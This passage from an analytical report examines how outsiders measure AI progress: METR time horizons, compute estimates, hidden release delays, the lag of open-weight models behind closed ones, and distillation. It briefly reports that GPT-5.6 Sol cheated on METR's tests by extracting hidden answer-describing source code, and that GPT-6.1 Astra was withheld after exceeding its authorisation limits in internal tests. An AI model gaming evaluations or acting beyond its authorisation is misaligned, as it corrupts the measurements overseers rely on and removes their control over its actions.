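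However, METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to follow the trend. The January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as "now nearly saturated". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to determine an upper limit. It was therefore unclear whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

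Later results are vaguer still. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, published by The Decoder, reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one attempt, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR doesn't regard either figure as a reliable measure of what the model can do.

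METR reached the same conclusion about public models more generally in its update of 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The ECI can be extended further, because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks, but its upper end is also unreliable. So few models had done well on the newest benchmarks that Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how difficult those benchmarks are.

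### Estimating the compute behind a closed model

Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose little about training compute. Analysts need this information to tell better techniques from larger training runs, and they usually have to estimate it for closed models (those that outsiders can use only through the company's service, if at all).

If the numbers of parameters and training tokens are known, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives an estimate. Otherwise, outsiders can start from the hardware:

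training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. If 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second run for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. An outsider may know from company announcements roughly how many chips a data centre contains, but not how many of them worked on one model or for how long. If the chip count could be off by a factor of 2, the training time by 1.5 and the utilisation by 1.3, the estimate could be almost four times too high or too low. It would also leave out any training done at other sites.

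Some analysts use a model's benchmark scores to estimate how much compute it needed. These estimates can be useful for other purposes, but they are circular as evidence about technique because they assume a normal relationship between compute and capability. An unusually efficient developer would appear to have used more compute than it did.

Epoch AI labels its estimates of training compute "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". According to its database documentation, the true value has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of about 3, 10 or 30 of the estimate, respectively. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is "Likely". Its estimates of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 are "Speculative".

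Grok 4's estimated compute is nearly eight times GPT-5's, yet it scored lower, 147 against 150. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI had much better techniques, because the compute estimates are so uncertain. If their errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-four chance that Grok 4 used less compute than GPT-5. Even a tenfold error is equivalent to about two years of algorithmic progress, if better techniques cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year.

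As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published even a speculative estimate of the training compute for that year's closed frontier models. Epoch AI's table has no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others, although it gives 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January. Direct testing can therefore show that closed models have improved in 2026, but not how much of the improvement came from compute.

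### How a changing release delay distorts the trend

The main objection to direct testing is that outsiders can test only the models they have access to. The best model inside a company may be months ahead of the best one on sale. For measuring progress, changes in this delay matter more than its length.

Let C(t) be the capability of the best model in existence at time t, and suppose that it grows at a constant rate, g. If the best model that outsiders can test is L years old, its capability is

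P(t) = C(t − L) = C(t) − g × L

The hidden lead is therefore g × L. When L changes over time, the growth of the public frontier is

public trend = g × (1 − dL/dt)

where dL/dt is the change in the delay per year, with the delay itself measured in years.

Suppose true capability grows by 15 ECI points a year, and the release delay rises steadily from two months to six over one year. The delay grows by four months in twelve, so dL/dt is one third and public capability grows by 15 × 2/3, or 10 points a year. The hidden lead grows from 2.5 points (15 × 2/12) to 7.5 (15 × 6/12). Someone who looked only at public models would conclude that progress had slowed by a third, even though true capability was still growing by 15 points a year.

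If the delay then stayed at six months, the public trend would return to 15 points a year, which matches the actual pace, but the public level would remain 7.5 points below the actual level. If developers later cut the delay back to two months within a year, the public trend would rise to 20 points a year, and the same observer would report an acceleration that hadn't happened.

The effect can also hide a real acceleration. If true growth had settled at 30 points a year and the delay were lengthening by six months each year, the public trend would still be 15 points a year. That couldn't continue for long, because after two years the public would be a year further behind.

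Actual releases come in jumps, so the delay grows by a day for every day without a new frontier release and drops when one arrives. The formula works best for averages over a year or more.

### What is known about unreleased models

Anthropic initially limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May. The case shows that a company can have a frontier model that most people can't use, but the size of the lead is very uncertain. Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, compared with an estimate of 12 for Opus 4.6. With a doubling time of four months, the difference amounts to less than two months of progress. The true lead could have been much larger, because 16 hours was only a lower bound, or zero, because the interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours.

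Under restricted access, the length of the delay also depends on who is doing the testing. The delay ended for METR and the selected organisations when they received the model, but it continued for an analyst without access who wanted to run a different test.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A correct proof of a new and difficult result shows that the model can solve at least some problems of that difficulty, and people can check the proof without access to the model. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

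The manuscripts are strong evidence about the level of one ability, but they don't yield a benchmark score or give the general lead in points or months. A model that produced 722 results from 1,000 attempts would be very different from one that needed 100,000, and the computing power used for each attempt matters too. Astra's uneven ECI results also suggest that a large lead in mathematics needn't mean a similar lead in software engineering.

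A release delay can have little to do with capability. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests. The public frontier may therefore stay where it is because a new model is unsafe, even if that model is more capable than its predecessor. Without a published score, outsiders can't tell how much more capable GPT-6.1 was, and the version number doesn't show it. Withholding the model did not halt releases for long, as OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

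The best evidence on the length of the delay comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models METR examined, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the findings, Rodriguez describes all three as better than any model the public had seen.

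If that is right, the public frontier in early November was at least three months behind, because Model 2 had existed since July. At 15 points a year, three months is a hidden lead of about 4 points. This rough minimum assumes that Anthropic's internal tests give the same ranking as Epoch AI's would. Some of the delay is also ordinary preparation rather than concealment, since developers need time to test a model before they release it.

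### Did unreleased models hide an acceleration?

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

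This is hard to reconcile with the public ECI trend, which has stayed at 14 to 15 points a year, and unreleased models are an obvious explanation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks that reading fails once internal models are included.

The internal models make a sustained acceleration more likely, because several points on a steeper line are better evidence than one jump. But they changed the estimate only slightly. The documentation for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had already given a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. Applying the release-delay formula to these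 two numbers gives 1 − dL/dt = 1.7/1.9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to a delay that grew by a little over a month in a year. To hide the entire doubling, the delay would have had to grow by about six months in that year.

Most of the disagreement with Epoch AI's trend must therefore come from something else. For one thing, the tests are different. Anthropic's index relies on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and hugobowne warns in *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes, that the index's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd couldn't find a clear explanation for the difference between the indices. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and other tasks in which a model works independently, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's.

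The measured acceleration also depends on whose models the analysis includes. It fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. A company can also speed up while the best public score, which may come from a different company each time, keeps rising at the old rate.

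Another limit would remain even with more access. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and not to messier work. Critics find the same weakness in the time horizon.

### Developers' own figures

Developers can test every model they have, so their figures could in principle remove the release delay. But outsiders can't check those figures, and companies have reasons to prefer some results to others. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's findings appeared, which gave it a reason to welcome evidence of rapid progress. It also had a reason to report a speedup below a factor of two. Rodriguez explains that the company had committed to having specific security measures in place by the time AI sped up its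 research enough to make two years of progress in one.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much room a company has in wording its results. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a larger overall effect plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" and "about two" were both accurate, but they would give readers different impressions.

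Staff surveys are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A person who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, so the company as a whole speeds up far less. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case.

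In November, OpenAI tried a more objective measure by publishing the perplexity of its models over time, and it suggested that other companies do the same, Mowshowitz reports. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Perplexity has no ceiling of 100 percent, and a developer can calculate it for an unreleased model without revealing how the model works. But the results depend on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. Perplexity also leaves out much of what later training adds, such as the ability to carry out a long task.

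### Early access for outside evaluators

Independent evaluators can test a model before its release, but only under conditions the developer sets. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received more, including the model's private reasoning and a version called "railfree". It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

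These tests make the scores more trustworthy but do little to reduce the delay. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon only after the model is public and the estimate is ready, so the public gets an independent result at about the time of release or later, when it can already test the model itself. METR also can't cover every model. One evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and in mid-2026 its chart still had no result for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

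METR's work inside Anthropic went further by producing a published trend that included models nobody outside the company could use. METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

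That is a reasonable argument for withholding techniques, but a weaker one for withholding scores and dates, which are all the release-delay formula needs. If an evaluator published each internal model's score on a fixed set of tests and the month its training ended, outsiders could estimate both g and L. They would learn how far behind they were, and whether the gap was growing, without learning how the developer had trained the model.

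## Open-weight models as a dated record of capability

An evaluator inside a company can test models that the public can't, but everyone else has to trust the published results. Anyone with the hardware can check a result from an open-weight model, even years later, because the developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. A closed model can change or disappear from its developer's service.

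Open releases also reveal a model's size, and developers often publish enough about the training data for outsiders to estimate the compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores about 22 points higher on the ECI than the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training it took little more than a quarter of the compute used for GPT-4. If those estimates are roughly right, a bigger training run can't explain the gain.

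When an open model matches a closed one, the capability no longer depends on one company's secrets, because anyone can use the open model without knowing how the company built the closed one.

### How to calculate the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. For an open model with score S, let D be the date on which its weights came out and T the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least S. Then

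open-weight lag = D − T

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and the model scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table of May 2026. The first model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.5. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and GPT-5.1 scored slightly less. Kimi K2.6 therefore came out 153 days, or about five months, after the first closed model to pass its score.

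That lag is measured on the day of release, and it grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K2.6 would have been 183 days behind by 20 May. The average lag over all the days in a period is therefore longer than the average over release days alone.

The formula also leaves out every closed score that no open model has matched yet, because those scores have no D. This shortens the average, since the slowest matches are still missing. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes such a case from 2025 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Eleven months after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models, no open model had caught up with them on these tasks.

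### Why eight points can go with four months

The gap in score compares the best closed and open models on the same day. In late April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a gap of nearly 8 points. If the closed frontier improves at a steady rate of g points a year, the two gaps are related by

gap in time = gap in score / g

Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 points from 1 January to 28 May 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 11, and an average lag of four months, for which it gives no interval. With the closed frontier rising by 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would correspond to a lag of about seven months rather than the reported four.

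Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up. For each day, it takes the best open model available and looks for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resamples the benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up.

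Suppose Kimi K2.6 passes this test against the best closed models of December 2025 but fails it against the stronger ones released on 5 February 2026. On 20 April it would then be 75 days behind, compared with 153 days by the simple comparison of scores, because 4 February was the last day on which the closed frontier was not significantly better.

Epoch AI reports that the average lag would rise from four months to six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. This accounts for two months of the three-month difference between four and seven. The remaining month is small enough that it could come from rounding and from the formula's assumption that the frontier moves at a steady rate, when it moves in jumps.

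Under the 5 percent rule, an open model can appear to have caught up sooner because fewer people have tested it. A model with few benchmark results has a less certain score, so it outscores a slightly better model in more of the random samples.

The gap in score and the lag in time can also move in different directions. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, so at that pace an 8-point gap would have meant a lag of 16 months. If closed models improve faster and the gap in score stays the same, the lag shrinks even though open models are no closer in capability. If the lag stays the same instead, the gap in score grows.

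### Estimates of the lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied widely over that period. Open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, and Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as the match although it scored 125 against GPT-4's 126. Later, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

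Epoch AI describes the four-month lag it found in 2026 as slightly larger than before. The lag may have grown, but the two figures are weak evidence of that. Four months is well inside the interval around the earlier estimate, and the method had changed from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days.

Other estimates use the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which also combines many benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies the D − T formula to 23 open models, each the best of its time. The lags range from 2.2 to 9.8 months, and in June 2026 the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind. The lag on this index had been shrinking since mid-2024, and in the same month Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to it that reached zero on 3 December 2026. He gave this projection little weight because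 the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, still found a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole period, because each benchmark is informative only until models master it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek's revised R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview in May 2025, after 8.5 months. Among agents, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

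Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves in each era. This result rests on only three eras and depends on which model they use as the starting point. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their agent benchmarks. If GPT-5.2 is the starting point, catch-up time has fallen by less than a third since the reasoning era. The WeirdML results also conflict with their conclusion about the revised R1, which improved on those tasks but did not catch up with o1.

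Tests of a single kind of ability have often given longer lags. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also used simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. In one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

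AISI's range of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps in its records. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, also found that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models, although it was probably the best open model at its release.

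In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported on Epoch AI's version of the ECI for cyber skills. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This result doesn't continue the narrowing of the gap that AISI had found, though the two organisations use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, gives a lag of about seven months on a visual test in which models reason about photos of furniture assembly.

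| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict rule) |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
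| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Agent tasks, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

GLM-5.2's lag ranges from 3.4 months to nearly seven in this table. Its release date is fixed, so the spread comes entirely from the choice of test and closed model. A change of a month or two between estimates that use different tests is therefore weak evidence of whether open models are catching up.

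### Public and private benchmarks

Cloutier and colleagues explain that a developer can tune its model to a public benchmark by building training exercises that closely resemble the tasks. If open developers do this more than closed ones, open models will appear to catch up sooner than they really do.

A 2026 comparison of eight private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and nine public ones put open models roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the release of the first closed model to pass each threshold and the release of the first open model to pass it. For instance, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag was about 4.3 months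 for each threshold where o1-preview was the first closed model to pass and R1 was the first open one.

On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two kinds share no tests, so their agreement makes the trend more believable. It also suggests that public benchmarks remain useful for tracking changes in the lag, even if they understate its length by almost half.

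Tuning is a likely reason for the difference but may not be the only one. The groups contain different kinds of tests, and all the benchmarks in the reasoning category, which had the longest lags, were private. Testers who want to protect private questions often run open models through independent hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Closed developers also had more access to some of the private tests. OpenAI, for example, had material from one mathematics benchmark, which may have helped its models pass the thresholds early. All three problems would make the private lag look longer than it is.

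Other evidence also suggests that headline scores overstate open models' capability. DeepSeek V4-Pro was only 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index, but on AISI's 32-step attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, partly because of the software around Fable, though their own tests may rank K3 higher.

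Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which put it ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's broader cyber index, however, put it half a year behind the frontier. Such a difference can be innocent, since a model may simply be good at one kind of task, but anyone who took the CyberGym score as a measure of general cyber ability would have been badly misled.

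Epoch AI expects its four-month figure to be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

### Developers choose which models to open, and when

The lag also depends on business decisions. Meta was long the best-known advocate of open weights, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward" in a July 2024 essay. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark as a closed model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), written just before the release, mentions that Meta planned to eventually offer open versions of its new models.

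Muse Spark scores 155.1 on the ECI. If Meta had published the weights when it released the model on 8 April, Muse Spark would have been the best open model on 20 April, ahead of Kimi K2.6. The first closed models to reach its score came out on 5 February, so the lag on 20 April would have been 74 days instead of 153. Publishing the weights of this one model would have cut the lag by about half without changing which models existed or what they could do.

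Other developers have also switched between open and closed releases. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after the success of DeepSeek-R1, while Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases. Of the 96 models that the research firm RedMonk tracks, 51 percent are open in some form, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. When a developer stops opening its best models, the recorded lag grows even if its research is going well.

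The date D can also be ambiguous, because developers sometimes announce a model before they publish its weights. An analyst who uses the announcement as D will get a shorter lag than one who uses the date when anyone could download the weights. RedMonk finds that the wait between announcement and publication has generally grown longer, and that the reasons for it have shifted from safety reviews towards commercial considerations. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1 and never published those of Llama 4 Behemoth. In August 2026, Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3.

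Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence, but its licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version restricts commercial use. Both count as open-weight models because anyone can download them. However, the larger model's capability may not be freely available to a company that wants to sell a service based on it.

Closed developers' choices affect the other end of the measurement. T is the date on which a closed model became public, so the release delay matters here too. Let L(closed) be that delay for the closed model and L(open) the delay for the open one. The time between the two models' completion is

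lag in completion = (D − T) + L(closed) − L(open)

Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable. If the public lag were four months and the closed developer had waited 114 days to release its model, the open developer would be nearly eight months behind, less whatever time it spent preparing its own release. So the public lag is a poor measure of how far one developer's research trails another's, even when the test scores are accurate.

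### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese developers dispute that their progress relies on distillation.

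A distilled model has the abilities it shows in a sound test, so it remains good evidence of capability. But it is partly a copy of the frontier model it learned from. If an open model matches a closed one after training on its answers, the match doesn't show that the open developer invented the necessary techniques, or even knows them. Counting the two models as separate inventions would count some of the same work twice.

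The best quantitative evidence on the benefits of distillation is in Keeping up with the GPTs, which concludes from rather patchy data that distillation can probably reduce a developer's compute needs several-fold. Some of the data comes from an experiment in which DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a set of competition problems. It is hard to give one overall figure because the savings differ so much between the two benchmarks.

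The results also show how much gets lost when the student is smaller than the teacher. Sizes here are active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
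| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored within 5 points of its teacher on MATH but 22 points behind it on GPQA. Someone who had only the MATH scores would conclude that distillation had transferred nearly all of the teacher's ability. A distilled model can have a short lag on one benchmark and a long one on another, which may partly explain why estimates of the lag disagree.

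Evidence from broader sets of tasks suggests a similar saving from distillation. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they are based on, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56 percent of comparisons. However, the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, especially when a task depends on recalling facts. Using fewer tokens or parameters also doesn't necessarily reduce compute by the same factor.

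Copying on this scale takes little data. Researchers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Training a large model from scratch could plausibly take 10 trillion.

A several-fold reduction in compute from distillation is large compared with a lag of a few months. If better techniques cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold each year, a developer that lost a threefold reduction from distillation would need either three times the compute or about another year of better techniques to reach the same level. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent closeness of open models to closed ones could depend on access to the closed models.

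The saving is probably still too small to make up for the difference in resources. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Reasoning models also usually need a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and training on copied answers can't fully replace it. So open developers must be doing much of the technical work themselves. DeepSeek has published its own methods, including one for training reasoning models. The evidence for these inventions is in its papers rather than in the weights.

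Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, so if an open model overtook every closed model on a broad set of private tests, that would be fairly strong evidence of invention rather than copying.

If distillation falls, the effect on open models could show how much they have relied on it. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and closed developers now hide more of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful training material. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models, many of them open, lag by three to six months, and that the lag could grow to about nine months if such measures work. But their developers were losing access to rented chips at the same time, so it would be unclear which restriction had caused a longer lag.

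### What the lag bounds

The lag sets an upper limit on how long one company can have a capability to itself. If a closed model first reaches a level on date T and an open model matches it on date D, the public had to rely on closed models for that level for a period of D − T. A single company's exclusive period may have been shorter, because another closed developer could have matched it first. The typical limit is four to six months on the ECI and appears to be eight to ten months on the private benchmarks. For estimating how long a dangerous capability will remain behind a company's safeguards, a relevant private test is more useful than a general index.

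This limit applies to people who can run the open model. Kimi K3 is too large to run practically on a personal computer, so users need a data centre or hosting service. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. A capability can therefore stop being exclusive to one company some time before it becomes cheap or private to use.

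The lag between a closed model and the open model that matches it does not measure how long a technique stays secret. Suppose a company discovers a training method in January and releases a closed model based on it in April, and a rival's open model matches that model in August, a lag of four months. A researcher may have taken the method to the rival in February, in which case the secret lasted one month and the rival spent the rest of the time finding compute and training its model. Or the rival may have distilled the closed model without learning the method, which could then stay secret for years after the capability became public.

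## How much progress comes from techniques only one company has

The open-weight lag doesn't show how much the leading developers depend on proprietary technique, meaning know-how that lets one developer get more performance than others from the same compute. If frontier progress comes mainly from such know-how, public indicators miss its main cause. They miss much less if progress comes mainly from bigger training runs, because outsiders can roughly track chips, data centres and spending.

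In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, and that proprietary techniques matter more for small, efficient models.

### How the regression works

Performance means the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, adjusted for random guessing. Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, and the researchers added closed models from other sources. They calculated training compute as six operations per parameter per token. Many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. On the leaderboard, 770 models come from only 211 base models, so the data contain far fewer than 809 separate training runs.

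The equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

where y is the score as a fraction and β₀ is a constant. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50 percent, about 1 for 73 percent and about 2 for 88 percent. Unlike the score itself, it has no ceiling, so a straight line can fit it.

The coefficient β is the gain from ten times the compute. The period effect is the average gain shared by models released in the same period, compared with the first of three periods, which ended in September 2023. The developer effect, which Mertens and colleagues call the "secret sauce", is how much better a company's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The model effect is whatever remains.

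They estimate β at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 30 percent to about 49 percent, or one of 80 percent to about 90. Any other effect can be converted into the amount of compute that would have produced the same gain:

compute factor = 10^(effect / β)

The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.69, so better shared techniques had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. The middles of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the effect for the middle period was already 0.70, so the regression shows no further shared gain after the first half of 2024.

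### Differences between developers

Applying the same formula to the developer effects gives these compute factors:

| Developer | Effect in log-odds (standard error) | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 |
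| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 |

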